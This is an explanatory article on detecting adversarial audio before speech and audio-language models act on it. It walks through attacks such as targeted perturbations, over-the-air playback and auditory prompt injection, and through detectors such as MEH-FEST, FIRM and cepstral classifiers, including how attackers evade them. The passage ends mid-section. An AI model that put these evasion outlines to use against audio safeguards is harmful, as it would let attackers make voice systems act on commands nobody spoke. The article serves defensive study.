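# Detecting adversarial audio before a model acts on it, and the cost of false alarms on natural speech

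## What is adversarial audio, and what does a detector decide?

Adversarial audio is a recording that an attacker has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give an output the attacker wants. To a person it usually sounds like the original, perhaps with a faint hiss. A speech recogniser, which turns speech into text, may transcribe it as a different sentence. A speaker-verification system, which decides whether the speaker is the person claimed, may accept an impostor. An audio-language model, which is a language model that takes sound directly as input, may follow an instruction that nobody spoke.

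An input-time detector is a test that flags adversarial recordings before anyone releases or acts on the model's output. This is difficult because benign audio, meaning any recording that nobody has altered to mislead a model, can also be unusual. It includes recordings with bad phone lines, wind, toddlers or cheap microphones, as well as clean studio speech.

### Sound as numbers

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at fixed intervals. Each measurement is a sample. Speech models commonly use 16,000 samples a second (16 kHz), so five seconds of speech becomes a list of 80,000 numbers, as shown in Hugging Face's *Introduction to audio data*. The sampling rate also limits which frequencies a recording can hold. A wave needs at least two samples per cycle, one for the rise and one for the dip, so 16 kHz audio contains nothing above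 8 kHz. Telephone networks pass only frequencies under 4 kHz, according to *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*, a chapter of Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin's textbook. A system that receives audio by phone therefore gets no trace of an attack above 4 kHz.

Any complex sound is a sum of simple waves of different frequencies. Software can cut a recording into short slices and measure how strong each frequency is in each slice. A spectrogram plots the results, with time running across, frequency running up, and shade or colour showing strength. Many speech models take as input a mel spectrogram, which spaces the frequencies roughly as human hearing does, with finer detail at the low end.

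Strength is usually given in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the wanted sound with the power of the unwanted:

signal-to-noise ratio = 10 · log₁₀(power of signal / power of noise)

At 20 dB the speech has a hundred times the power of the noise, and at 0 dB their power is equal. A drop of 6 dB roughly halves the amplitude, which is the height of the wave.

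### From sound to text

*Automatic Speech Recognition* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. The recogniser takes a 25-millisecond window of sound every 10 milliseconds and computes a column of mel-spectrogram values, called a frame, from each window. One network, the encoder, turns the frames into lists of numbers that represent the sound. A second network, the decoder, produces the text one token (a letter or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the sound and the text so far. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at each step.

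Some recognisers have no decoder and give letter probabilities for every frame. A fixed rule then merges repeats and deletes a special blank symbol, so frames labelled c, c, blank, a, a, t become "cat". In both designs, the transcript shows only the highest-scoring option, so the text changes if a change in the sound raises the second-best option just above it.

Early audio-language models put a speech recogniser in front of a text model, while newer ones skip the transcript. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, sort the newer models into those that take in sound as discrete tokens drawn from a learned codebook, those that take it in as continuous features projected into the space the model uses for words, and those that do both. Their attacks on 13 such models had average success rates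 of 79–96%. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, describe a trade-off in which discrete tokens can lose acoustic detail that matters for safety, while continuous features keep the detail but give attackers more opportunity. Detecting attacks on these newer models is harder because there may be no transcript to inspect, and an open-ended reply can vary even without an attack.

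### A small change, fitted to the model

The difference between the adversarial recording and the original is the perturbation. Chen (2022), in *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems*, writes it sample by sample:

a[n] = s[n] + p[n], with |p[n]| ≤ ε

Here s is the original, a the adversarial recording, p the perturbation, and ε a small limit that no sample of p may exceed.

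Such a small perturbation can change a model's output because it is fitted to the model, and its loudness has little to do with it. Suppose a model's score were a weighted sum of those 80,000 samples, with every weight either +1 or −1. Shifting each sample by one unit in whichever direction raises the score would raise it by 80,000. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by about 283, the square root of 80,000, because it mostly cancels itself out.

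Real recognisers are not weighted sums, so that simple picture explains only part of how attacks on audio work. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, found that one step in the locally best direction could spoil a transcript but not produce a chosen one. Producing a chosen transcript took repeated optimisation through the whole recogniser. Earlier targeted attacks had either produced only phrases that sounded like the original or synthesised new, noise-like audio. Carlini and Wagner took 100 clips from the Common Voice collection, chose ten wrong transcripts for each, and made DeepSpeech, a neural speech recogniser, produce every one of them exactly.

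The perturbation's peak was on average 31 dB below the recording's, or about one thirty-fifth of its amplitude. Making classical music transcribe as a chosen sentence took a louder perturbation, averaging −20 dB, while making speech transcribe as nothing took one below −45 dB. The attack that hides speech may therefore also leave the smallest trace.

These recordings were also fragile. Adding random noise too weak to change the transcript of a normal recording removed the attacker's sentence. Carlini and Wagner could make versions that survived such noise, but the perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder, roughly three times the amplitude. Surviving MP3 compression required an increase of about 15 dB. Much of detection relies on this tradeoff, because quieter perturbations tend to be easier to disrupt.

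A cloned voice is not in itself adversarial audio. Text-to-speech and voice-conversion systems generate speech that imitates someone, and a recogniser will transcribe it correctly. Adversarial audio may contain a genuine human voice throughout, so a test for machine-made speech can miss it. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), the fifth in a series of challenges on fake speech, was the first to include adversarial attacks. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) lists them separately from text-to-speech and voice conversion when it describes that dataset. The definition also excludes a replayed recording of the real customer and a person saying something malicious aloud to an assistant. The categories can overlap, since an attacker can perturb a cloned voice.

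### What attackers want, know and can reach

A targeted attack aims at one particular output, such as a chosen sentence or acceptance as a chosen customer. An untargeted attack only needs the output to be wrong. Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks mostly uninteresting for transcription, because turning "sentence" into "sentense" achieves little. Their reasoning holds for a single misspelling, but it applies less well to a medical dictation in which every other word is wrong.

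White-box attackers have the model's parameters, as Carlini and Wagner did, while black-box attackers must work from the model's responses or a stand-in model. Black-box attacks can still be effective. FAKEBOB, the attack on speaker verification that Chen set out to detect, uses only the scores the system returns, and Chen cites a 99% success rate for it.

Adversarial audio can reach a model as a file or over the air. In a file-based attack, the model receives the samples exactly as the attacker wrote them. In an over-the-air attack, a loudspeaker plays the recording and a microphone picks it up. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, explain that the second route is harder because background noise, echoes and the loss of strength with distance all distort an already small perturbation. Carlini and Wagner's recordings did not work when played over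 the air. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, made perturbations that still worked under simulated room distortions, and separately made others that listeners in a human study could effectively not hear. Wang and colleagues measured attack success rates of at least 33.5% against speaker verification after real playback, when the attack allowed for the playback in advance. Playback weakens these attacks but does not prevent them, and it also changes the evidence available to a detector, which receives the perturbation mixed with the room's noise and echoes.

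### A score and a threshold

Chen frames detection as a choice between two hypotheses, that the recording is original (H₀) or that it is adversarial (H₁). The detector computes a single detection score from the recording and raises an alarm if the score passes a fixed threshold.

Definitions of adversarial audio differ. Chen classifies audio by whether it was tampered with, so an impostor speaking in an unaltered voice belongs under H₀, and a perturbed recording belongs under H₁ even if it failed to fool the system. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) instead defines an adversarial example by its effect, requiring its transcript to differ from the original's by more than a set amount. Failed attacks count only under Chen's definition, so detection rates based on the two definitions may not measure the same task.

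An adversarial recording that sets off the alarm is a true positive, and a benign one that does so is a false positive. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial recordings flagged. The false positive rate is the share of benign recordings flagged. Here are ten invented recordings, with an alarm whenever the score is above the threshold:

| Recording | Truth | Score | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
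|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobook | benign | 0.05 | – | – | – |
| Phone call | benign | 0.10 | – | – | – |
| Office meeting | benign | 0.20 | – | – | – |
| Altered clip 1 | adversarial | 0.40 | alarm | – | – |
| Child at home | benign | 0.45 | alarm | – | – |
| Altered clip 2 | adversarial | 0.55 | alarm | alarm | – |
| Caller on a windy street | benign | 0.60 | alarm | alarm | – |
| Altered clip 3 | adversarial | 0.65 | alarm | alarm | – |
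| Altered clip 4 | adversarial | 0.80 | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| Altered clip 5 | adversarial | 0.90 | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| **True positive rate** | | | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| **False positive rate** | | | 40% | 20% | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.3, the detector catches every attack but also blocks two clips of natural speech, the child and the windy call. At 0.7, it blocks no natural speech but misses three of the five attacks. No threshold classifies all ten clips correctly, because the windy call scores higher than two of the altered clips. Only a better scoring method could fix that. Half the clips in the table are attacks, but attacks are rarer in real traffic, so a larger share of the alarms there would be false.

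### Three places to find evidence

Detection does not change the model it protects. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) contrasts it with adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked examples, and with preprocessing, which alters every input to try to disrupt the perturbation. A detector flags a suspected attack but does not remove it, so someone still has to decide whether to refuse the recording, ask the speaker to repeat it or call a human.

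A detector can reach that verdict from the signal alone. Chen's detector measures how much high-frequency energy remains in the quietest moment of a recording, where natural speech leaves little and a perturbation may leave more. It took at most 3.4 milliseconds per recording in his experiments. The weakness of any such test is that it doesn't measure how the sound affects the model.

A detector can also use transcripts of altered copies as evidence. Hussain and colleagues transcribe the recording, transform it mildly, transcribe it again, and raise an alarm if the two texts differ too much. This method relies on the brittleness that Carlini and Wagner noticed in adversarial audio. The equivalent for speaker verification compares the match score before and after cleaning the audio. Wang and colleagues object that such comparisons often assume the attacker targeted the same model the detector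 uses, when a black-box attacker may have targeted another.

Finally, a detector can examine the model's own probabilities and internal states. *DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) is based on the intuition that an attack leaves a recogniser less certain, with probability spread over more tokens at each step. Reading those probabilities requires no extra run of the recogniser, but it does require access to them, which a company that rents a closed recogniser may not have.

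Only a signal-based detector works without running the protected model. The other two kinds run the model and hold back its output until they decide whether the audio is adversarial. Detectors that use altered copies of the audio run the model more than once. If the model is a voice agent that can send email, the detector has to decide before the email is sent.

A detector that runs the speech recogniser is also affected by the recogniser's weaknesses. Jurafsky and Martin give rough word error rates, from around 2023–24, of 1.4% on clean audiobooks, 16.2% on interviews with African American speakers and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. A recogniser that gets one word in four wrong at a dinner party may well have low confidence, and change its transcript when the audio is slightly altered, even without an attack.

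## What traces does a perturbation leave in the signal?

Many perturbations sound like faint hiss because attackers limit how much each sample can change. If the limit is ε, the strongest perturbation moves nearly every sample up or down by close to ε. These changes follow no steady rhythm, so they have no pitch. A fitted perturbation isn't random, but its spectrum can look much like that of white noise, which is made of independent random samples and has the same average power at every frequency. In *FIRM*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2021) plotted the difference between a recording and a version attacked under this kind of limit, and found it spread almost evenly over time and frequency.

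Speech is uneven in both frequency and time. Most of its energy lies between 300 Hz and 4 kHz (Bakhturina, Lavrukhin and colleagues, 2021, *Hi-Fi Multi-Speaker English TTS Dataset*), and it arrives in bursts with gaps between them. As an invented example, suppose a vowel has an amplitude of 0.1, the pause after it has an amplitude of 0.0001, and a perturbation adds 0.0005 throughout. The perturbation is then 46 dB weaker than the speech during the vowel, but 14 dB stronger than the rest of the signal during the pause.

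High frequencies are a good place to look for the same reason, except during sounds like "s" and "f", which are themselves a kind of hiss and reach well above 7 kHz. A detector that averaged high-frequency energy over a whole recording could flag a sentence full of "s" sounds as an attack. Measuring only the recording's quietest moment avoids this problem.

### MEH-FEST, step by step

That is what Chen does in MEH-FEST, whose name stands for the minimum energy in high frequencies from the short-time Fourier transform. The short-time Fourier transform is the calculation behind a spectrogram. It has four steps here:

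1. Cut the recording into short frames, and fade each one in and out with a smooth curve called a Hann window.
2. Compute the strength of each frequency in each frame.
3. Add up the squared strengths above 7 kHz. In 16 kHz audio this covers 7–8 kHz, the top eighth of the spectrum.
4. Take the smallest of these sums as the detection score, and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold D.

In symbols, with X_j[k] for the transform of frame j at frequency k:

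score = min over j of E_j, where E_j = Σ |X_j[k]|² over the M frequencies above 7 kHz

How high should the score be if the quietest frame contains nothing except white noise? Let the frame have W samples, each with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The transform at one frequency is a weighted sum of those samples. Each weight is the window's value w[n] multiplied by a rotation, which changes its phase and leaves its size alone. Squaring the sum gives one squared term for every sample, plus many cross terms between different samples. The samples are independent, so the cross terms average to zero, which leaves

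average of |X[k]|² = σ² · Σ w[n]²

The Hann window is w[n] = ½(1 − cos(2πn/(W−1))). Over its single cycle the cosine averages 0 and its square averages ½, so w² averages ¼(1 + ½) = 3/8. The sum of the squared window values is therefore (3/8)(W−1), and adding up M frequencies gives

average energy in one frame = (3/8)(W−1)Mσ²

For example, a 25-millisecond frame has 400 samples. If the transform's frequencies are 40 Hz apart, 26 of them lie from 7 to 8 kHz, and the average energy is (3/8) × 399 × 26 × σ², or about 3,890σ².

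However, the score is the minimum over many frames, which is lower than the average because even steady noise fluctuates. With the illustrative settings, the energy varies from frame to frame by roughly a quarter of its average, so the lowest of a hundred frames is somewhere near half the average. Anyone who ignored this difference would underestimate how much noise it takes to produce a given score.

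### The threshold in numbers

Chen's benign recordings had a mean score of 4.19 × 10⁻⁵ and a standard deviation of 3.68 × 10⁻⁵. He set the threshold three standard deviations above the mean:

D = 4.19 × 10⁻⁵ + 3 × 3.68 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.52 × 10⁻⁴

After the correction for the minimum, this corresponds to white noise with σ = 2.72 × 10⁻⁴, where the loudest possible sample is 1. This noise is very faint, with a standard deviation of about nine of the 32,768 steps that a standard 16-bit file has on each side of zero.

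In tests, MEH-FEST raised no false alarms on 120 benign clips and missed 1 of 1,872 adversarial ones. It is fast and needs no examples of attacks to set its threshold.

The result for benign clips is weaker than it looks. A test of 120 clips is too small to rule out a false positive rate of a couple of percent, and the highest benign score was 1.51 × 10⁻⁴, less than 1% below the threshold. Energy grows with the square of the volume, so turning that clip up by 1% would have triggered a false alarm. Doubling the volume of an average benign clip would quadruple its score to 1.68 × 10⁻⁴, also over the threshold. A fixed energy threshold therefore depends on the microphone's gain setting unless the system first adjusts every recording to a standard level, though this also amplifies the background hiss in recordings of quiet speakers.

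The three-standard-deviation rule also gives less protection against false alarms than people often assume. In a normal distribution, about 0.13% of values lie that far above the mean, but the benign scores can't be normally distributed. Energy is never negative, and a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation would put about 13% of its values below zero. The benign scores must therefore have a longer tail on the high side. Without knowing the shape of a distribution, we can guarantee only that no more than 10% of its values lie at least three standard deviations above the mean.

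The threshold σ of 2.72 × 10⁻⁴ is about −71 dB relative to full amplitude. Chen's figures therefore imply, though he did not test this, that steady white hiss above about −71 dB would set off the alarm without any attack. If speech averages −26 dB, a plausible level, the alarm would go off whenever the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 45 dB. Bakhturina and colleagues required only 40 dB for the subset they labelled clean in a dataset for training synthetic voices. Real background noise is often weaker at 7–8 kHz than white noise of the same overall power, so the comparison overstates the problem for a humming fridge, but it is about right for a cheap microphone with a hissy amplifier.

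### How clean were the benign clips?

Chen mentions that some of the clips had audible background noise. All 120 benign test clips still scored below the threshold, so any noise in them must have been weak above 7 kHz, at least in the quietest frame. That could be because room noise is mostly low-pitched, or because of where the recordings came from.

They came from LibriSpeech, a collection of about 1,000 hours of English read aloud. According to OpenSLR's *LibriSpeech ASR corpus*, its audio was taken from MP3 files of LibriVox audiobooks, which volunteers record. MP3 makes files smaller by discarding sound below the threshold of hearing, as *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) explains, so it is likely to remove faint hiss at 7–8 kHz in a pause. Some volunteers will have removed this hiss already, because LibriVox's *Noise Cleaning* shows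 them how to sample background noise and then reduce noise throughout the recording. Bakhturina and colleagues found LibriVox samples with denoised pauses, and many others with the high frequencies missing.

*HiFiTTS-2* (Langman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides decent evidence against a general loss of high frequencies, though. It went back to the original files behind 44.7 thousand hours of LibriVox English, and about 36.7 thousand hours, or 82%, met its requirement that the sound extend to at least 11 kHz. MP3 has therefore not removed everything above 7 kHz from most of these audiobooks.

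Langman and colleagues averaged the power spectrum over the first 30 seconds of each audiobook, then looked for the highest frequency within 50 dB of the peak. Loud speech dominates such an average, so it doesn't settle what happens in the pauses, which are what MEH-FEST measures. An MP3 encoder adjusts its encoding for each short stretch of sound, so a file can have plenty of energy at 7–8 kHz during an "s" and next to none in the silence that follows. LibriSpeech most likely keeps its high frequencies during speech but has cleaner pauses than raw microphone audio. Confirming this would require measuring the 7–8 kHz band directly in those pauses.

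If that is right, Chen's threshold is too low for a live microphone, and whoever deploys the detector would have to recalibrate it on their own recordings. A higher threshold lets attackers add louder noise. Raising D fourfold would let through noise with twice the amplitude.

Telephone audio has the opposite problem. It stops at 4 kHz, so every recording scores close to zero, attacked or not, and the detector never raises an alarm. The same can happen with files labelled 16 kHz, because their top band may be empty too. Langman and colleagues point out that people often store audio at a higher sampling rate than the original recording had, and they name Common Voice as one collection with such files.

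### Quieter attacks and other attacks

An attacker who knows about MEH-FEST can make the perturbation smaller. Chen tested this on a speaker-verification system built on a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), an older statistical way of describing a voice, and found that smaller perturbations cut the attack success rate from 97.87% to 61.47%.

This trade-off seems to favor the defender less once the perturbations shrink further. When Chen halved them again, the attack success rate fell to 42.06%, but the detector missed 93.16% of the adversarial recordings. If both figures describe the same set of recordings, at least 35% of all attempts fooled the verifier and got past the detector, which is enough for an attacker who can try several times. The detector doesn't stop attackers, but it forces them to accept more failures, which would somewhat help a bank that locks an account after three bad attempts.

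Chen then studies other evasions, each with a counter-measure, and presents the exchange as a game between attacker and defender. The game continues because the score depends on one frequency band and one frame, so a perturbation that leaves out either lowers the score. A defender can respond by measuring other bands or more frames. But those contain more speech, which varies much more than silence, so each response makes benign scores harder to tell apart from adversarial ones.

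MEH-FEST's performance also seems to depend on the kind of attack. *NCCR* (Pu, Song and Wang, 2025) compares it with the paper's own detector on LibriSpeech, using three white-box attacks and FAKEBOB, the attack that Chen designed MEH-FEST to catch. The column of results that matches the paper's description of MEH-FEST shows about 0.98–0.99 for FAKEBOB and 0.69–0.86 for the others. These figures appear to be AUCs, which would mean that for the hardest attack a random adversarial recording outscored a random benign one only 69% of the time. The exact numbers deserve some caution because the paper is an unfinished preprint that ends with a to-do list and promotes a rival method, but the pattern is believable. FAKEBOB is a black-box attack, so the attacker must guess which changes are useful and probably adds more plain noise. A white-box attacker can calculate which changes matter and may put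 less energy into the pauses. This explanation is a guess, and differences in the size of the perturbations could produce the same result.

### Perturbations that hide under louder sounds

The attacks described so far limit how much each sample changes, which is a crude way to make a perturbation hard to hear. A listener may notice a small change in a silent pause but miss a much larger one during a shout. The shout hides the change through auditory masking, in which a loud sound makes other sounds at nearby frequencies harder to hear. Some attackers use a psychoacoustic model, a set of equations that estimates how loud a sound must be for a listener to hear it at each moment and frequency, and keep the perturbation below that level. Qin and colleagues used this method to make the perturbations that their listeners could barely detect.

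MP3 encoders use the same kind of model to remove sound that people won't hear, while the attacker uses it to add a perturbation where people won't hear it.

Masking changes where a perturbation's energy lies. Tao and colleagues plotted a perturbation of this kind and found that its shape was similar to that of the speech. It was strong where the speech was strong, including at high frequencies, and weak where the speech was weak. This weakens any detection method that examines pauses, because the quietest frame of the recording is also the frame in which the attacker has added least. MEH-FEST should therefore give such recordings scores close to those of benign audio, though this is a prediction, because Chen's tests used FAKEBOB. A classifier trained on whole spectra has much more information than a simple measure of energy and might find subtler signs.

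### FIRM

Tao and colleagues remove most of the high-frequency energy, rather than measuring it, and check whether the speech recogniser's transcript changes. They argue that existing attacks rely heavily on high frequencies, which people hear poorly but recognisers still use. The spectrograms that illustrate this come from a single recording, so most of the support for the claim is the detector's performance.

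Their tool is a recursive filter, which computes each new sample from recent input samples and from its own recent outputs. In the standard version of FIRM the formula is

y[i] = c₀x[i] + c₁x[i−1] + c₂x[i−2] + c₃y[i−1] + c₄y[i−2]

where x is the original sound, y is the filtered sound, and the five coefficients are positive and add up to 1. This is a weighted average of neighbouring values, and averaging neighbours smooths out fast changes. In 16 kHz audio, a wave at 8 kHz flips between up and down at every sample, so averaging almost cancels it. A wave at 200 Hz takes 80 samples to complete a cycle and hardly changes between neighbours, so it passes through nearly intact.

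FIRM transcribes the recording before and after filtering it, and raises an alarm if the word error rate between the two transcripts is too high. In one example, filtering changed one word in the transcript of a benign 24-word sentence, from "less" to "left". In an attacked version of the same recording, filtering removed the attacker's sentence and restored a garbled form of the original.

The filter also has a random element. FIRM draws new coefficients for every sample it computes, so an attacker can't know in advance which filter the recording will pass through. Tao and colleagues compared this with a filter whose coefficients stay fixed, and with an earlier detector by Yang and colleagues (2019), which transcribes part of a recording and checks the result against the same part of the full transcript. They used two speech recognisers, DeepSpeech with Common Voice clips and Lingvo with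 LibriSpeech clips. The middle three columns give the AUC:

| Attack | Recogniser | Yang and colleagues | Fixed filter | FIRM | FIRM's true / false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | DeepSpeech | 0.697 | 0.991 | 0.972 | 95.3% / 5.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner | Lingvo | 0.988 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 99.9% / 0% |
| Qin and colleagues, masked | Lingvo | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 99.9% / 0% |
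| Qin and colleagues, made to survive room echoes | Lingvo | 0.578 | 0.879 | 0.965 | 87.1% / 5.7% |

Masking hides a perturbation from listeners, and probably from tests of energy in pauses, but it did not protect the attacker here because the attacker's sentence still depends on fine detail that the filter destroys. The attack that survives room echoes was harder to detect, as one would expect, since preparing for distortion also partly prepares an attack for the filter. However, that attack worked only 33.49% of the time in Tao and colleagues' simulated rooms.

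The table makes detection look better than it would be in real use, for two reasons. Tao and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each attack, from a word error rate of 0.93 in the first row to 0.64 in the last, but the operator of a real system doesn't know which attack is coming. The false positive rates also differ by collection. In the first three rows, FIRM flagged 5.7% of benign clips from Common Voice and none from LibriSpeech, at nearly the same threshold. The recogniser also changed, so the recordings may not fully explain the difference, but a voice service that wrongly flagged one clip in eighteen would quickly annoy its customers.

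The amount of smoothing also affects detection. When Tao and colleagues made the filter combine 11 values instead of 5, the AUC for Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech fell from 0.972 to 0.893. They suspect that the longer filter makes the output unstable. The best setting differed between this attack and the one built to survive echoes, for which it was 7 values, with an AUC of 0.980.

Tao and colleagues then tested attackers who knew about the defence. These attackers moved their changes to lower frequencies, which reduced the fixed filter's AUC to between 0.62 and 0.76. On DeepSpeech, it caught only 25% of attacks at a 10% false positive rate. So the high-frequency trace is largely a feature of existing attacks, and attackers can avoid leaving it when they have a reason to. FIRM did much better, with an AUC of at least 0.963, and caught 94% of the attacks on DeepSpeech at an 8% false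 positive rate. That test used 100 recordings, and the attackers worked with a simplified approximation of the random filter because the exact version took too much computation. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who models the randomness better might evade FIRM.

### What a microphone does to ultrasound

Ultrasonic commands leave a different trace, which comes from the microphone. The attacker plays a spoken command at frequencies too high for people to hear, and the microphone shifts it down into the audible range. Tao and colleagues list DolphinAttack, a 2017 demonstration of inaudible commands, among the attacks that synthesise completely new audio. Such commands have no original recording to subtract, so they fit the definition of adversarial audio only loosely.

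A detector can't simply check for ultrasound, because a 16 kHz recording can't hold any. It has to look for side effects of the shift. An ideal microphone's voltage is exactly proportional to air pressure. A real one adds a small part proportional to the *square* of the pressure, and squaring mixes frequencies together, so that two inaudible tones 400 Hz apart produce an audible one at 400 Hz. This is what makes the command audible to the machine. The same squaring also distorts the command, and the recording comes out roughly as

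recorded sound = v + c·v²

where v is the intended speech and c is a constant that depends on the equipment and the attack.

The extra v² term should be detectable in two ways. First, v² is never negative, so it pushes the waveform in one direction and makes the peaks on one side of zero larger than those on the other. Second, v² rises and falls with the loudness of the speech, which changes a few times a second with the syllables. This adds energy at frequencies well below the pitch of a human voice.

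Both signs follow from the physics of the microphone, which doesn't establish how often a detector would catch them. They can also appear in natural recordings. Wind and a hand brushing against a phone produce low rumbles, although these don't usually follow the timing of the speech. Puffs of breath on "p" and "b" do. Someone shouting too close to a cheap microphone will overload it and distort their own voice in a similar way. Many recording systems filter out the lowest frequencies to get rid of rumble, which would remove the second sign before a detector could measure it.

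## Can a trained classifier find these traces, and what does background noise do to it?

MEH-FEST and FIRM each test for a trace that their designers chose in advance. Developers can avoid choosing a trace by training a classifier on recordings labelled benign or adversarial. Training adjusts the classifier's weights until its scores separate the two groups as well as they can. The classifier may combine pauses, high frequencies and patterns that no one thought to measure. It may also depend on differences unrelated to attacks, such as which microphone recorded the benign clips.

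### Cepstral features

Many of these classifiers take cepstral features as input, which describe the shape of a sound's spectrum in a few numbers. Nielsen and Tan (2022), in *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition*, compute them in five steps:

1. Cut the recording into 32-millisecond frames, with a new frame every 16 milliseconds.
2. Compute the power at each frequency in each frame.
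3. Apply a filter bank, a row of overlapping filters along the frequency axis. Each filter adds up the power in its own range, with most weight on the middle, and gives one number.
4. Take the logarithm of each number.
5. Apply a cosine transform, which rewrites the list of logarithms as a sum of cosine curves.

Apart from a scaling constant, the last step is

c_n = Σ log(E_m) · cos(πn(m − ½)/M), summed over the filters m = 1 to M

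where E_m is the energy from filter m. The coefficient c₀ gives the overall level, c₁ the tilt between low and high frequencies, and later coefficients finer and finer ripples.

The logarithm helps a detector a lot. Suppose a perturbation adds 0.01 units of energy to every filter. If a filter already holds 1 unit of vowel energy, its energy rises by 1% and the logarithm hardly changes. If it holds only 0.001 units, its energy rises elevenfold and the logarithm changes much more.

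The filter bank can undo this advantage, because it replaces all the frequencies within a filter's range with a single sum. The usual choice spaces the filters evenly on the mel scale:

mel(f) = 1125 · ln(1 + f/700)

With 20 filters covering 0–8 kHz, this formula makes the lowest filter about 190 Hz wide and the highest about 1,860 Hz wide. Only five filters peak above 4 kHz. This coarse resolution at high frequencies suits a speech recogniser, since human hearing is also coarse there, but it loses detail in the range where a perturbation stands out most from speech.

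Nielsen and Tan address this by reversing the filter bank, so that the narrow filters cover the highest frequencies. Fifteen filters then peak above 4 kHz. Seven of those peak above 7 kHz, the band that MEH-FEST measures, compared with one in the ordinary mel bank. The reversed bank captures less detail at low frequencies, but this matters less for a detector than for a recogniser.

### An early classifier

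Samizade, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection by Classification for Deep Speech Recognition*, trained a classifier on ordinary mel features and published the data. Their white-box set contains 900 recordings made with Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech and 900 benign clips from Common Voice. Their black-box set contains 1,800 attacked and 1,800 benign clips of single spoken commands. The black-box attack, by Alzantot and colleagues, uses only the outputs of a model that recognises those commands.

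The classifier was a small convolutional network whose input was a table of frames and coefficients. It slides small grids of weights over this table to detect local patterns wherever they occur. When trained and tested on the same attack, it correctly classified 99.31% of the white-box test set and 98.42% of the black-box test set. It also scored above 99% on attacks whose target sentences had lengths absent from the training data.

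The networks were less accurate on attacks they hadn't been trained on. The network trained on white-box attacks classified 82.07% of the black-box set correctly, but the one trained on black-box attacks got only 48.76% of the white-box set right, which is no better than guessing, since half of each set was benign.

### Nielsen and Tan's detectors on clean audio

Nielsen and Tan used the same public data and nearly the same network, but changed the features. They cut every recording into 512-millisecond blocks, each with 31 frames and 20 coefficients per frame. The network scored each block. They compared five filter banks: mel, inverse mel, linear (every filter equally wide), gammatone (filters modelled on the inner ear) and inverse gammatone. For each condition, they trained five networks from different random starting points and averaged the AUC.

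| Trained on | Tested on | Mel | Linear | Inverse mel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | White-box | 0.941 | 0.961 | 0.980 |
| White-box | Black-box | 0.576 | 0.692 | 0.946 |
| Black-box | White-box | 0.527 | 0.625 | 0.672 |
| Black-box | Black-box | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| Both | Both | 0.966 | 0.979 | 0.989 |

Reversing the mel filter bank raised the AUC on white-box attacks from 0.941 to 0.980, and inverse gammatone features did about as well, at 0.981. The gain was far larger on a type of attack the detector had not been trained on. Detectors trained on white-box attacks were not much better than chance at detecting black-box attacks when they used mel features, but reached an AUC of 0.946 when they used inverse mel features.

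In the other direction, the inverse mel features reached only 0.672, and the five runs varied widely. A likely reason is loudness. Nielsen and Tan describe the black-box perturbations as more audible, and Samizade and colleagues thought them closer to everyday noise. A network trained only on loud perturbations can separate them with a crude rule that misses quiet ones, while a network trained on quiet perturbations may well respond to loud ones too. The experiment can't confirm this, because the two sets also differ in their source recordings and in the model under attack, and part of the failure may come from those differences.

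The transfer results also depend on details of the setup. Samizade and colleagues got 82% accuracy with mel features when they trained on white-box attacks and tested on black-box ones. On a balanced set, a detector that accurate must have an AUC above 0.576. They used whole recordings and 40 coefficients per frame, while Nielsen and Tan used half-second blocks and 20 coefficients, and either difference could affect the results.

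The 2022 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* objects that classifiers of this kind need a separate model for each threat. The last row of the table suggests otherwise for known attacks, since one network handled both kinds with little or no loss in performance. The main difficulty is detecting attacks that are missing from the training data.

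Even the 0.980 may overstate the method's performance. The white-box set uses Common Voice, and some Common Voice files may have an empty top frequency band. Inverse mel features are ideal for detecting anything an attack adds there. The band would rarely be so clean in live audio from a 16 kHz microphone.

### Pauses and speech

Nielsen and Tan also used an automatic tool to split the white-box recordings into speech and pauses, and trained detectors on each. Inverse mel detectors trained and tested on pauses reached an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.944 for those trained and tested on speech. The detectors trained on speech did better on pauses, at 0.987, while those trained on pauses dropped to 0.823 on speech.

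This agrees with the reasoning behind MEH-FEST, and it adds that speech itself carries usable evidence, which a detector would need to catch perturbations hidden under loud sounds. But background noise is also most exposed in pauses. In speech recorded on a bus, for example, the gaps between words contain mostly bus noise.

### Adding background noise

Nielsen and Tan mixed six kinds of noise into the white-box set: a cafeteria, a bus, a city square, a kitchen, babble (many people talking at once) and speech-shaped noise (steady noise with the average spectrum of speech). They added each at signal-to-noise ratios of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 dB, and trained separate networks for every combination of type and level. They tested each network on exactly the type and level of noise it had trained on, which would be impossible in a real deployment.

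These are the AUCs for three of the six noises:

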